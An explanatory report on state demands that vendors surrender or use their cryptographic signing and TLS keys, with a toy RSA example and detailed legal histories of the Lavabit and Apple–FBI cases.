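# Government compulsion of technology vendors to sign with or hand over cryptographic keys

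## What cryptographic keys do, and three ways a state can demand them

A cryptographic key is a number that a computer uses to scramble data, unscramble it, or mark it as coming from a particular source. Companies that sell phones, run email services or design chips keep secret keys that all their customers depend on. Anyone with the right key can read those customers' messages or decide what software their devices will run. Governments have tried to obtain such keys, or to direct how companies use them, for criminal investigations and intelligence. The United States went to court to do this against the email provider Lavabit in 2013 and Apple in 2016. Britain and Australia have passed laws that let officials demand technical help, and Russia and China have made demands by other means. AI chip designers hold the same kind of keys for the firmware (low-level software) that their chips run,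 so the earlier cases bear on what governments may ask of them.

In this report, a vendor is a company that makes or runs a product and holds keys that its customers' devices or data depend on.

### Public and private keys

For most of the history of secret writing, sender and receiver needed the same key, and someone had to carry it between them beforehand. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed a way to avoid this in the 1970s, and *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems* (Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1978) presented a practical version called RSA, after its inventors' initials. Each user has a public key, which anyone can see, and a private key, which only the user holds. Either key reverses what the other does, but working out the private key from the public one would take more computing power than anyone has.

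A private key has two uses, and the first is unlocking data. In the Lavabit appeal ruling, *In re: Under Seal*, Judge Agee (2014) compared the public key to a self-locking padlock that anyone can snap shut on a box but only the holder of the private key can open. A web or email server has such a private key, called the TLS key (SSL key in older documents). An outsider with a copy can impersonate the server without customers seeing a warning. In older set-ups, the outsider can also read traffic as it passes and unlock traffic recorded months earlier. Forward secrecy prevents this by having the two ends agree a fresh key for each connection. A copied TLS key then does not unlock recordings, and its holder has to step into the middle of a live connection to read anything.

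The second job is signing. The owner applies the private key to a message and attaches the result, which is called the signature. Anyone can then apply the public key to the signature, and if the original message comes out, the signature must have come from someone who holds the private key. Unlike a signature in ink, a digital signature depends on the message as well as the signer. Otherwise, as Rivest and colleagues pointed out, a recipient could move it from one document to another.

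### A signature in small numbers

UT Austin's *RSA Algorithm Example*, a teaching sheet, builds a toy pair of keys from the primes 3 and 11. Their product is n = 33. Subtracting one from each prime and multiplying the results gives 2 × 10 = 20. The public exponent is 7. The private exponent, when multiplied by 7 and divided by 20, must leave a remainder of 1, so 3 works because 7 × 3 = 21. The public key is (7, 33) and the private key is (3, 33). Calculations with either key keep only the remainder after division by 33.

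Suppose the message is the number 2.

- To sign it, the owner raises 2 to the private exponent: 2³ = 8. The signature is 8.
- To verify it, anyone raises 8 to the public exponent: 8⁷ = 2,097,152, which is 33 × 63,550 + 2. The remainder is 2. It matches the message, and the check succeeds.
- Now someone changes the message to 3 and leaves the signature alone. The same sum still gives 2, and 2 is not 3. The check fails.

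To make the forgery pass, the forger would need the signature for 3, which is 3³ = 27, and computing it takes the private exponent. Anyone can find that exponent here by factoring 33 into 3 and 11. Rivest and colleagues recommended primes of 100 digits each, which give a product of 200 digits. Researchers have since factored numbers of that size, and vendors now commonly use numbers about three times as long.

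The same toy keys can also encrypt and decrypt data. A stranger who wants to send the owner the secret number 2 raises it to the 7th power, gets 128, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 29. The owner cubes 29, gets 24,389, divides by 33, and finds the remainder, 2. The owner can use the private exponent 3 both to decrypt and to sign, though vendors normally keep separate keys for the two jobs.

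Real systems sign a hash of the message instead of the message itself. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file gives a different one. Signing the message directly would allow a forgery that MIT's *Recitation 7* (2023), a set of course notes, sets as an exercise. A forger can choose a signature first and then compute the message it fits. If the forger chooses 5, then 5⁷ = 78,125 leaves a remainder of 14, so 5 is a valid signature on the message 14, made without the private key. When systems sign hashes, this method gives the forger only a hash, with no practical way to find a file that matches it. Hashing also lets one short signature cover an operating system of several gigabytes.

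### How a device decides what to run

Code signing applies this method to software. The vendor signs each program with its private key, called the signing key, and each device carries the public key needed to check the signature. The iPhone is a good example, partly because Apple publishes an outline of the process and partly because an engineer described it in the 2016 court case. *Declaration of Stacey Perino in Support of Government's Reply* (Perino, 2016), written for the FBI, explains why only Apple could supply software that the phone would accept. The following sequence is drawn from that declaration and from Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* and *Secure software updates*.

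1. During manufacture, Apple places its public key in the Boot ROM, a piece of memory on the processor that no later software can change.
2. When an update is due, the phone sends an Apple server the fingerprints of each part of the new software, the identity number of its own chip, and a nonce, which is a random value for one-time use.
3. The server compares the fingerprints with the versions that Apple currently permits. If they match, it adds the chip's number and signs the whole package.
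4. The phone checks the signature, and checks that the number and the nonce are its own. Then it installs the software.
5. Each time the phone starts, the code in the Boot ROM runs first. It uses the public key to check the next program, the bootloader, before letting it run. The bootloader checks the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the checking continues upward from there. If an early check fails, the phone drops into a recovery mode.

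The chip's number isn't secret, but the signature covers it. Editing the number to make the package fit a second phone makes the signature invalid, just as changing 2 to 3 did above. The nonce stops anyone from reusing an old package. Apple therefore takes part in every installation, while many other vendors sign an update once and send the same file to everyone.

The device in this sequence uses only the software, the signature and the public key, so it cannot tell whether the vendor signed willingly. The signature on the message 2 is 8 whether the owner computed it gladly or under threat of a fine. *Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the US standards agency NIST written with staff of the National Security Agency, says that a signature identifies "who was in control of the code at the time it was signed". A company acting under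 a court order is still in control of its code in this sense. The paper's list of threats to a signing system includes theft, insiders, intruders and honest mistakes, but not an order from a government. The safeguards it recommends would not stop such an order either. For example, it recommends requiring two people to approve each signature, but both work for the company that has to obey.

### Three kinds of demand

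A state can demand the use of a vendor's keys in three ways. In a key surrender, the vendor gives the state a copy of the key, as a US court ordered Lavabit to do. In compelled signing, the vendor keeps the key but must sign something the state wants, as in the order requiring Apple to produce special software for one locked iPhone. A capability order requires the vendor to build or keep the ability to help with later requests, and the state can issue one before it has a particular suspect. An ordinary demand for data, in which the vendor looks up and hands over a customer's records, is none of these.

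| | Key surrender | Compelled signing | Capability order |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many customers are exposed | Everyone who relies on the key | One, if the signature covers a device's number; otherwise every device that accepts the file | Possibly every user of the product |
| Whether the vendor sees each use | No | Yes | Only if the vendor operates the capability |
| Whether it can be undone | Only by replacing the key, which some devices do not allow | Mostly, by deleting the signed file | Yes, once the law lets the vendor remove the capability |
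| Who could notice | Almost nobody | The vendor's staff; outsiders only if they get hold of the file | The vendor's engineers, and perhaps researchers who examine the product |

The more customers share a key, the more of them are affected when it is surrendered. Lavabit had five key pairs, one for each mail protocol, and more than 400,000 users, so a key obtained to access one account could affect every user, as Agee observed. A surrendered signing key affects every device that trusts the matching public key. The state can then sign any software on its own premises without leaving a trace in the vendor's logs, though it still has to write that software. Schneier's *Another FBI Filing on the San Bernardino iPhone Case* quotes a 2016 footnote in which the US government accepted that it would need Apple's source code as well as the signing key to modify the iPhone's software itself.

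The two sorts of key also differ in how well a vendor can recover from losing control of one. A vendor can replace a TLS key and shut out whoever holds the old one, although traffic recorded without forward secrecy stays readable. Signing keys are harder to replace. Many vendors use their most important key only to certify lower-ranking signing keys, and they can revoke a lower key that leaks. If the top key leaks and its public half is stored in unchangeable memory, the vendor cannot fix devices already sold, so Cooper and colleagues advise against making such built-in public keys permanent. Apple's use of permanent memory protects the iPhone against tampering, but it also means that Apple could not fix iPhones already sold if its top key leaked.

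Some vendors keep their signing keys in hardware security modules, sealed machines that produce signatures on request and resist attempts to copy the key out. This may defeat an order to hand over the key, but it does nothing against compelled signing. *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), pointed out that the government can demand a signature without taking the key. A year before the Apple case, *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) warned that governments might coerce or bribe vendors into signing compromised updates for particular users.

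Compelled signing is the easiest of the three to confine. The US government, in its *Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016), argued that Apple could keep possession of the special software throughout and destroy it afterwards. Because the signature would have covered the phone's device number, the file would not have worked on any other phone. This seems right for a single order, but it doesn't limit how many orders may follow, and the same method works for a file with no device number in it. Outsiders would also be unlikely to find out, since, as Princeton CITP noted, investigators who hold a phone can keep it off the internet so that only they and the vendor ever see the altered software.

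Capability orders are harder to judge in general because their effects depend on the design. An order to keep an existing unlocking tool in a guarded room exposes few people. An order to leave a service without some form of encryption exposes all its users to anyone who can access the servers, including criminals, even before the first request arrives. The vendor sees every use if it answers each later request itself, but it may see none if it has to build a means of access that officials operate on their own, which comes close to a key surrender.

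### Warrants, orders, notices and gags

The legal form of a demand determines who must approve it and where the vendor can object. A warrant is a judge's permission to search or seize something. In the United States, the judge must first find probable cause, roughly a good reason to expect evidence of a crime. A warrant is directed mainly at the officers who carry it out, though it can list keys among the things they may take, as the Lavabit warrant did. A court order tells a named person or company to do something. In the Apple case, the US government used a warrant to search the phone and a separate order to make Apple help. That order was based on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". The Supreme Court held in 1977 that orders under the Act can bind a company that has done nothing wrong. A third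 American form, the subpoena, requires its recipient to produce documents or other evidence. A company that defies a court risks being held in contempt, which can mean a fine that grows until it complies, as with Lavabit's fine of $5,000 a day.

A minister or senior official issues a ministerial notice under powers granted by statute. No court hearing is needed first, although the statute may require a judge or a second official to approve the notice. The best-known examples are the technical capability notices in Britain, under a 2016 Act, and Australia, under a 2018 Act, which share a name but have different limits.

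Any of these demands can come with a gag, a legal ban on telling anyone that the demand exists. A court may impose the gag by sealing the case, or the statute behind a notice may contain it. The Apple order was unusual because the FBI let the company publish it on the day it was issued. A gag hinders outside scrutiny most in a case of compelled signing, because the vendor's staff may be the only people outside government who know. If they have to keep quiet, customers can only check the signature, which will be valid.

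## Handing over a key: Lavabit in 2013

Lavabit was a small email company in Dallas, Texas, owned solely by Ladar Levison. In June 2013 the FBI learned that the target of a criminal investigation had an account there. The courts kept the target's name secret, but the legal publication Lawfare identified the alleged user as Edward Snowden, the contractor who had just leaked documents from the National Security Agency.

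Lavabit encrypted its paying customers' stored messages so that nobody could read them without the customer's password, and it used TLS to encrypt everything that passed between customers and its servers. The government eventually demanded the TLS keys, though it first asked for much less.

### From a metadata order to a daily fine

The government first sought ordinary records, obtaining a subpoena and a court order on 8 and 10 June for the customer's billing details and other account information, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief of the United States* (2013). Lavabit supplied the billing details. Agee's appeal ruling describes the later orders.

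On 28 June a magistrate judge issued a pen/trap order for the account. The name comes from telephone surveillance, where a pen register records the numbers a line dials and a trap-and-trace device records the numbers that call it. For email, one device does both jobs, collecting metadata such as senders, recipients, times and login details. The order ran for sixty days and did not let the FBI collect the contents of messages. It also required Lavabit to supply all the information and technical help the FBI needed to install and use the device.

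FBI agents met Levison the same day. He gave them the impression that he could decrypt the customer's data but said he would not, because Lavabit did not want to defeat its own system. The magistrate judge then issued a second order, which required Lavabit to provide the data unencrypted and warned of criminal contempt.

For the next eleven days Levison ignored the FBI's requests to talk. On 9 July the district court ordered him to appear a week later and explain why it should not hold him and his company in contempt. Prosecutors asked him on a conference call whether he would provide the keys, and he did not say. He then told them he would not come to the hearing unless the government paid his travel costs. They responded with a grand jury subpoena, which allowed them to pay but also required him to bring the keys. They later withdrew the subpoena.

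On 16 July, the day of the hearing, the government obtained a warrant under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law on access to the messages and records that providers hold. The warrant covered everything needed to decrypt the target's communications, "including encryption keys and SSL keys", and included a gag order. Levison appeared without a lawyer. He agreed to let the FBI install its device but objected to giving up the keys, because doing so would compromise all the secure traffic on his network. Judge Claude Hilton postponed the question of the keys to a later hearing. The FBI installed the device, but most of what it captured was unreadable.

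Levison then found a lawyer and asked the court to quash (cancel) the warrant and the subpoena. Hilton refused on 1 August and ordered him to produce the keys by 5 p.m. the next day. The new order relied on both the warrant and the original pen/trap order, a detail that later decided the appeal. Shortly before the deadline, Levison gave the FBI an 11-page printout of the keys in 4-point type. It was largely illegible, and the FBI could not use a key without getting every character right.

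Prosecutors asked for the keys in a standard electronic file but did not get one. On 5 August Hilton imposed a fine of $5,000 a day until the keys arrived in electronic form. On 7 August Levison left a disk with the keys at the FBI's Dallas office and, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, shut Lavabit down the same day. By then the government had lost about six weeks of data on its target.

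### Why one account's keys opened every account

Lavabit's customers sent their usernames and passwords inside the encrypted connection, so a device attached to the line could record the network address a connection came from but not the account it belonged to. To find one customer's metadata, the FBI had to decrypt every customer's traffic, pick out the target's and discard the rest.

All Lavabit's customers shared its five key pairs, for technical and financial reasons. The government said it needed all five to monitor a single account, since a customer might use any of the mail protocols. Sharing keys among customers was normal. Facebook had one private key for more than 1.26 billion users, according to *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation in Support of Appellant* (2013), which the digital rights group filed in support of Lavabit.

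The TLS keys could also expose stored mail, which Lavabit protected with each customer's password. Customers sent their passwords over the TLS connection when they logged in, so anyone who held the keys and intercepted the traffic could collect passwords and, with access to the servers, use them to open stored messages. Lavabit's *Brief of Appellant* (2013) added that the government could decrypt traffic it had intercepted before it received the keys. Forward secrecy would have prevented this, but few services used it in 2013.

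### Levison's offer to collect the data himself

Three days before the first hearing, Levison had proposed an alternative to giving the government the keys. He offered to write software that recorded the target's login and logout times, the network address used, and the address fields of each message, such as "To", "From" and "Date". For $2,000, he would deliver the data at the end of the sixty days, or periodically as his schedule allowed. Daily deliveries would cost another $1,500.

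Prosecutors rejected Levison's offer because the order required real-time results. They also doubted that his charges were the "reasonable expenses" that the law allowed. Agee added that the government could not have checked the data, a concern given Levison's apparent hostility. The U.S. Department of Justice explained that a live network address can help agents find a fugitive. It also complained that Levison made the offer fifteen days into a sixty-day order and had still not started the work by 1 August, although his lawyer estimated it would take twenty to forty hours.

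Lavabit answered in its *Reply Brief of Appellants* (2013) that it was odd to blame Levison for not starting work on a plan that prosecutors had rejected, and that they had never asked him to justify the price.

The worry about accuracy is hard to take at face value. The government acknowledged that agents are usually happy to let a provider run a pen/trap order on its own equipment, which means trusting that provider too. By then, though, they no longer trusted Levison, who had avoided them for two weeks and had once driven away from his home while agents were trying to serve the subpoena. The timing was a more serious problem, because under the basic offer the FBI might have received nothing until late August. Daily deliveries, for $3,500, would have come much closer to what the order required and might have spared both sides the dispute over the keys.

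### The arguments about the two statutes

Lavabit appealed the contempt finding to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia. It argued that neither statute behind Hilton's order gave the government a right to the keys.

The pen/trap statute requires a provider to give the help "necessary to accomplish the installation" of a pen register. For a trap-and-trace device, the provider must give help "including installation and operation". Both clauses call for doing this unobtrusively and with as little interference as possible to the customer's service. Lavabit took this to mean that a provider might have to show agents which cable to tap, but did not have to make the tap useful. It also argued that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to let officials take a key to every customer's mail.

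The U.S. Department of Justice replied that a device unable to decode addresses was not a pen register, since the statute defines one as something that "records or decodes" them. On this view, the FBI had not finished installing its device until it had the keys. Lavabit pointed out that the government's brief called the device "installed" at a time when Levison still held the keys.

Lavabit seems to have had the stronger argument on that point, but it doesn't help with the trap-and-trace clause, which also covers operation. Under that clause, the company had to argue that a provider need only help the device run unnoticed, even if it produces nothing readable. That is a strained reading of a duty to help operate something.

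Both sides also drew on a 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which requires phone companies to build networks that police can tap but exempts email providers. Lavabit said it therefore had no duty to run a service that was easy to tap. The government agreed that Levison could design his system as he liked, but said he still had to help with a lawful order. It cited 1994 congressional reports, according to which a phone company need not decrypt a customer's calls unless it had supplied the encryption and could undo it, both of which were true of Lavabit.

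The warrant raised a different problem, because the Stored Communications Act allows the government to obtain a record or other information "pertaining to a subscriber", and Lavabit said that its keys were information about the company. The government answered that information can pertain to one customer without being unique to that person. Phone records, for example, contain other people's numbers. Lavabit replied that a record that Hal called Mario is a fact about Hal, whereas the keys reveal nothing about any customer, and the company could replace them without referring to any customer. All the government's examples fit Lavabit's narrower reading of "pertaining", so this argument looks like the weakest part of the government's case.

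### Whether the demand asked too much

In the 1977 case on the duties of innocent companies, the Supreme Court also said that courts may not impose unreasonable burdens on them. The ACLU (2013), a civil liberties group that filed a brief for Lavabit, contrasted Lavabit with the telephone company in that case, a regulated utility that already used pen registers for its own purposes and could help the FBI with little effort. Lavabit's only product was security, so if it kept operating after handing over its key, it would be charging customers for a promise it knew to be false.

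The U.S. Department of Justice said nothing in the orders required Levison to close. He had warned customers in his privacy policy that Lavabit would obey the law, and his own lawyer had suggested a milder remedy, replacing the keys once the surveillance ended. The government had agreed to this and put the cost of a new key at about $100. Lavabit replied that the policy referred only to information about individual users. It also said the surveillance would last at least sixty days, and that the government could renew it simply by certifying that the data was relevant to an investigation.

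Some other companies shared Levison's view of the risk. Silent Circle, a competitor, closed its secure email service the day after Lavabit shut down, although it had received no demand. CryptoSeal, which sold private internet connections, closed that October and gave the Lavabit case as a main reason. These closures suggest that Lavabit's fear of losing customers was reasonable, but because they were voluntary, they don't prove that the order made its business impossible.

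### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and requires a warrant to describe specifically what officers may search and seize. Lavabit argued that officers may seize only the proceeds, tools or evidence of a crime. It said its keys were lawful business secrets, like the formula for Coca-Cola, and that nobody had used them to commit a crime.

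The government relied on *Warden v. Hayden*, a 1967 Supreme Court decision, for a broader rule that a warrant can cover anything that will help catch or convict a suspect. It also listed cases in which warrants had let officers take encryption keys and passwords. Lavabit replied that those warrants concerned the suspects' own keys and computers, and that a federal court in Maryland had rejected the same reading of *Hayden* in 2011.

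Lavabit also objected on behalf of its other customers. It compared the warrant to one that gave police the master key to a hotel when they had grounds to search a single room. EFF called it a general warrant, an open-ended search power that the Fourth Amendment was meant to ban. The U.S. Department of Justice answered that no separate keys existed for individual customers because Lavabit had chosen to use one key for everybody. It added that the FBI's device would discard other customers' data before any person saw it, and that an agent who went further would be committing a crime.

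Lavabit said that intercepting a message is a search, however briefly a machine holds it, and that the government had offered no evidence of how its device worked. If Lavabit was right about interception, the warrant allowed a search of hundreds of thousands of people whom nobody suspected of anything. But if a machine can read and discard a message without searching it, the other 400,000 customers were safe unless somebody broke the rules, and courts do not normally cancel a warrant because officers might abuse it. The government alone controlled the filter, and Levison could not check it.

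### GoDaddy revokes the certificate

A browser trusts a website's public key because a certificate authority, a company that vouches for websites' identities, has signed a certificate for it. In October 2013, when the press reported that the government had Lavabit's private keys, Lavabit's certificate authority, GoDaddy, revoked its certificate so that browsers would stop trusting it. EFF explained that an authority must revoke a certificate whenever it has evidence that somebody else, even a government, holds the private key.

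Lavabit had been closed for two months, so the revocation changed little. A working service would have lost its secure site until it obtained a new certificate. Revocation also depends on the certificate authority learning that the key has been disclosed. If Levison had kept Lavabit open and obeyed the gag order, GoDaddy would have had no reason to revoke the certificate, and customers would have continued to see it as valid.

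### What the Fourth Circuit decided

On 16 April 2014 all three judges upheld the contempt finding, without deciding whether the government had been entitled to the keys. Agee reasoned that an appeals court normally considers only arguments that a party made in the lower court, and Lavabit had never told Hilton that the pen/trap statute did not cover its keys. Levison had come closest at the July hearing, when he said that giving up the keys would compromise his network. Agee called this a "vague statement of personal preference", not a challenge to the court's authority.

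Lavabit explained its silence by saying that its lawyers had concentrated on the warrant and the subpoena because of what happened at the July hearing. Hilton had doubted there that his pen/trap order covered the keys, and prosecutors had said that they obtained the warrant to avoid litigating that point. Agee was not persuaded. The order of 1 August named the pen/trap order as one of its two grounds, so Lavabit knew from then on, at the latest, that it had to contest the pen/trap order. Its lawyer had also conceded at that day's hearing that the government was entitled to the information it wanted. Levison's lack of a lawyer for part of the case did not excuse the silence, and neither did public concern about the outcome, which Agee considered a reason not to decide the issue on an incomplete record.

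Lavabit could still have won by showing that Hilton had made a plain error, meaning one that is obvious under existing law, but it never argued this on appeal. The pen/trap order therefore stood. Either the order or the warrant was enough to support the contempt finding, so the judges did not address the warrant's statutory and constitutional problems.

Lavabit lost, but the ruling is a weak precedent for compelling providers to surrender keys. The Fourth Circuit did not decide whether the pen/trap statute covers a provider's TLS keys, whether such keys pertain to a subscriber, or whether a warrant for them satisfies the Fourth Amendment. A provider that raised these objections at its first hearing could still ask the court to decide them. The Justice Department nonetheless cited the Lavabit decision in its 2016 dispute with Apple, which also ended without a ruling on whether a company must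 surrender a key.

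## Ordering a company to sign software: Apple and the FBI in 2016

On 2 December 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, killed 14 people and injured 22 in San Bernardino, California. The couple died in a shoot-out with police later that day. FBI agents searching Farook's car under a warrant found a locked iPhone 5C. It belonged to his employer, the county health department, which agreed to a search of the phone but did not know the passcode.

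Investigators had the phone's online backups, but these stopped on 19 October, six weeks before the attack. In a declaration attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Ex Parte Application for Order Compelling Apple Inc. to Assist Agents* (2016), FBI agent Christopher Pluhar suggested that Farook might have switched the backups off, and prosecutors added that he might have done so to hide evidence. Pluhar had examined two of Farook's other devices, which someone had destroyed and thrown into a dumpster behind his home. If Farook destroyed them himself, he may have left the work phone intact because it held nothing important.

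Apple had already handed over data it held. The FBI now asked the company to write new software that would let agents guess the passcode. Apple refused, and on 16 February 2016 prosecutors applied for an order under the All Writs Act. Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym signed it the same day without hearing from Apple, but gave the company five business days to object.

### What Apple had to do

The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) required help with three things:

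- Apple had to bypass or disable the auto-erase function. If Farook had turned it on, ten wrong passcodes would make the data permanently unreadable.
- It had to let the FBI submit passcodes electronically, by cable or wireless link, instead of tapping each one on the screen.
- It had to make sure that the phone's software added no delay between guesses beyond what the hardware needed.

The order also outlined a method. Apple could supply a signed file that ran from the phone's temporary memory and left the installed operating system and Farook's data unchanged. The file would contain the phone's unique identifier so that it ran on no other device. Apple could load it at its own premises and let the FBI guess the passcode over a remote connection, in which case the software would never leave the company. Apple could also use a different method if the government agreed.

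### Why the FBI could not do this alone

To decrypt its files, an iPhone of this type combines the passcode with a 256-bit key fused into the phone during manufacture. Apple designed the chip so that software cannot read this key. The FBI therefore could not copy the encrypted data to a fast computer and guess the passcode there. It had to make every guess on Farook's phone, where Apple's software restricted guessing. According to Pluhar, the phone allowed four wrong guesses without a delay, then imposed a wait of one minute after the fifth, five minutes after the sixth, fifteen after the seventh and eighth, and an hour after the ninth. The tenth could destroy the data. With ten guesses, the FBI would have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a random four-digit code.

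Without those rules, only the speed of the hardware would limit how fast the FBI could guess the passcode. According to Apple's security guide, the calculation for each guess took about 80 milliseconds.

| Type of passcode | Possible codes | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Four digits | 10,000 | 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes |
| Six digits | 1,000,000 | 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours |
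| Six lower-case letters and digits | 2,176,782,336 | About 5½ years |

On average, a search finds the right code after trying half of the possibilities. Farook's passcode was numeric, so unless it was unusually long, the FBI could expect to open the phone within a day.

Even if the FBI had written such software, the phone's start-up checks would have rejected it because it lacked Apple's signature. A four-digit passcode is very weak by itself, and it protected the phone only because nobody except Apple could replace the software that counted the guesses. The data's safety therefore depended on Apple's signing key as well as the encryption.

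### The test from 1977

Both sides argued over a test from *United States v. New York Telephone Co.*, the 1977 Supreme Court decision on the duties of innocent companies. In that case the FBI wanted to put pen registers on lines that a suspected gambling operation was using. It could not find an inconspicuous place for its equipment, and the telephone company refused to lease it the lines it needed. The Supreme Court upheld an order to help after considering three factors:

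- how far removed the company was from the case;
- how heavy a burden the order placed on it;
- whether the government needed its help.

All three counted against the telephone company. The suspects were using its lines, it regularly used pen registers in its own business, the government would pay, and the FBI had found no other way.

### Apple's distance from the crime

The government argued that Apple was more closely connected to the case than the telephone company had been. Apple had written the phone's software, licensed it to customers instead of selling it, and made sure that the phone would run no other software without Apple's signature. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016) accused the company of "suzerainty" over its users' phones and pointed out that Apple's servers had been in contact with the phone in this case as late as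 October 2015. The Act was also not limited to utilities, since courts had used it against a credit card company and a landlord.

Apple (2016) replied that the telephone company's lines had been carrying a crime in progress, whereas Farook's crime was over and Apple neither owned nor held his phone. The landlord and the credit card company had only handed over existing footage and records. Apple argued that if a software licence was a close enough connection, every manufacturer would remain connected forever to every product it sold.

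That consequence follows from the government's argument, but it may not have helped Apple much. The Supreme Court had said that the Act reaches people "in a position to frustrate" a court order, even if they have done nothing to obstruct it. Apple was in that position with every locked iPhone because it had kept the power to sign software for itself. A vendor with sole control over what its devices run will struggle to persuade a court that it is a bystander.

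### How heavy the burden was

Apple engineer Erik Neuenschwander estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. The U.S. Department of Justice compared this with Apple's workforce of more than 100,000 and its annual revenue of over $200 billion, and offered to pay reasonable costs. Apple was unlikely to win on the labour burden alone, and most of its argument concerned other burdens.

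Apple objected that no court had ever used the All Writs Act to make a company create new software. The government cited two appeals court decisions on tracing telephone calls. In *Mountain Bell* (1980), which was binding on Magistrate Judge Pym, the telephone company had to program twelve computers. Apple checked the records of both cases and found that the "programming" in *Mountain Bell* meant a technician typing at a teletypewriter, and that the programming in the other case took less than a minute. Both companies already had the tracing function and used it themselves, for example to find faults or identify nuisance callers. The decisions show that a court can make a company reprogram its equipment, but they are weak support for making it design a product it does not want to exist.

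The two sides also disagreed about the danger to other iPhones. The government said that anyone who stole the software could use it only on Farook's phone, because changing the identifier would invalidate Apple's signature. Neuenschwander answered that Apple writes one operating system for all phones of a model and personalizes the signature only at installation. Once the special software existed, Apple could adapt it to another phone of the same model in minutes.

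These two accounts are compatible. A thief who had only the signed file could not have opened a second phone, but Apple, or an intruder able to use its signing system, could have opened any phone of that model. The main risk to other customers therefore came from later orders to sign the software again, and the other from a mistake in the device check. Security experts warned in a brief for Apple that a signed file not truly limited to one phone would act as a "skeleton key" for all phones of its class.

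More orders were almost certain to follow. Apple reported in its motion of 25 February that the Manhattan district attorney had 155 to 160 devices he wanted opened, and that officials in Sacramento had more than 100 (a legal blog reprinted the motion's introduction in *READ FULL-TEXT Apple Inc Motion To Vacate*, 2016). FBI director James Comey told Congress that he would "of course" use the Act again.

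The U.S. Department of Justice replied that a court should consider only the burden of the order before it. The Supreme Court had known in 1977 that the telephone company would face more pen register orders, and had not counted the burden of those. Apple had also extracted data from older locked iPhones under court orders for years and had never asked for payment. Apple cited a 1979 case in which safety inspectors wanted sawmill workers to wear monitoring devices that could catch in the machinery. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, had taken future risks into account in that case.

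The government's rule works well for pen registers, where the hundredth order costs a telephone company about as much as the first, but badly for software. The first order would have required weeks of engineering, and each later one only minutes of work and a new signature. Apple's claim of burden would have weakened with every order, while the number of phones opened went up.

Apple also feared foreign governments would demand the same tool. The U.S. Department of Justice said any such pressure came from Apple's decision to do business abroad. It added that China had requested data on more than 4,000 iPhones in the first half of 2015 and that Apple had supplied data 74% of the time. Apple answered that none of those requests had made it build software to weaken its own security.

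Finally, the two sides disputed Apple's motives. The US government said Apple was protecting its brand. Apple had once told customers on its website that it was "not technically feasible" for the company to extract data from newer phones for the police. Apple said it had run 627 advertisements in the United States since October 2014 and that none of them had promoted the phone's resistance to police requests. The motive probably mattered little, since the courts in the telephone cases had rejected objections based on customers' trust.

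### Whether the FBI needed Apple

Apple argued that the investigators had themselves eliminated one way to get the phone's data. Within hours of the attack, the county had reset the password of the phone's iCloud account to reach the older backups, and the phone could then no longer make a new backup automatically. The U.S. Department of Justice answered that the reset had made no difference, because agents had found the phone switched off, and an iPhone that has been off will not back itself up until someone enters the passcode. A backup would also have omitted some data, such as the phone's record of recent keystrokes.

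Apple also argued that the government had to show there was no conceivable way into the phone without the company, and that this meant asking other federal agencies for help. In a brief filed on 10 March, the government replied that the FBI had not canvassed every agency in 1977 either, and that in any case the "undisputed evidence" was that the FBI could not unlock the phone without Apple. On 21 March, the government told the court that someone else might be able to unlock it.

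### The 1994 wiretap law

Like Lavabit, Apple relied on the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA). Apple argued that iMessage and its mail program fell under the law's exemption for information services. It also cited a clause that does not let police agencies require "any specific design" of equipment or features from a communications provider, and the law's limits on when even a telephone company must decrypt messages.

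Louis Freeh, the FBI director when Congress debated the law, had told a senator that if messages reached the FBI encrypted, "that is my problem".

The government replied that CALEA covers what carriers must build in advance so that police can intercept messages in transit, whereas Farook's data was already stored on a phone. The clause about design provides only that "this subchapter" does not give agencies such a power, and Pym's order came from a court acting under a different law.

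The government's reading of the clause is better, because a law that does not grant a power does not abolish the same power under another law. Apple's broader argument was that Congress had decided how much help companies must give and had not required this much. Officials in the Obama administration had drafted an extension of CALEA, with fines and deadlines, and then dropped it. The U.S. Department of Justice called these "vague discussions" and cited Supreme Court rulings against drawing conclusions from bills that Congress never passed.

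### Code and signatures as speech

Apple also argued that the order violated the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. In Apple's view, code is speech, so a company ordered to write code that weakens security is being made to express an opinion it rejects.

The U.S. Department of Justice said that courts compel speech every day, for instance by calling witnesses. In 2011 Apple itself had asked a court to make its rival Samsung produce source code, the human-readable text of a program. The department argued that the order was about what the software did, and that Apple could put whatever comments it liked in the code, which nobody outside the company would see. It compared the case to a 2006 Supreme Court decision rejecting law schools' claim that hosting military recruiters forced them to endorse the army's policies.

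EFF, in a brief supporting Apple, gave more weight to the signature. It argued that Apple vouches for software by signing it, so the order would make Apple vouch for software it thought dangerous. This argument suits the case better than the one about writing code, because a signature is an assertion whether or not code is speech. How much a signature asserts is less clear. If it means only that Apple controlled the code when it signed, as the NIST paper on code signing describes, then the assertion would have been true. Its only recipient would have been Farook's phone. Pym never ruled on either argument.

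### The government's other option: taking the key

In a footnote to its reply brief, the U.S. Department of Justice raised the possibility of Apple handing over its signing key. Prosecutors wrote that they had not asked for Apple's source code and this key, which they called its "private electronic signature", because they thought Apple would find such a request "less palatable". They added that if Apple preferred to hand over both, its programmers might have less work to do, and cited the Lavabit ruling.

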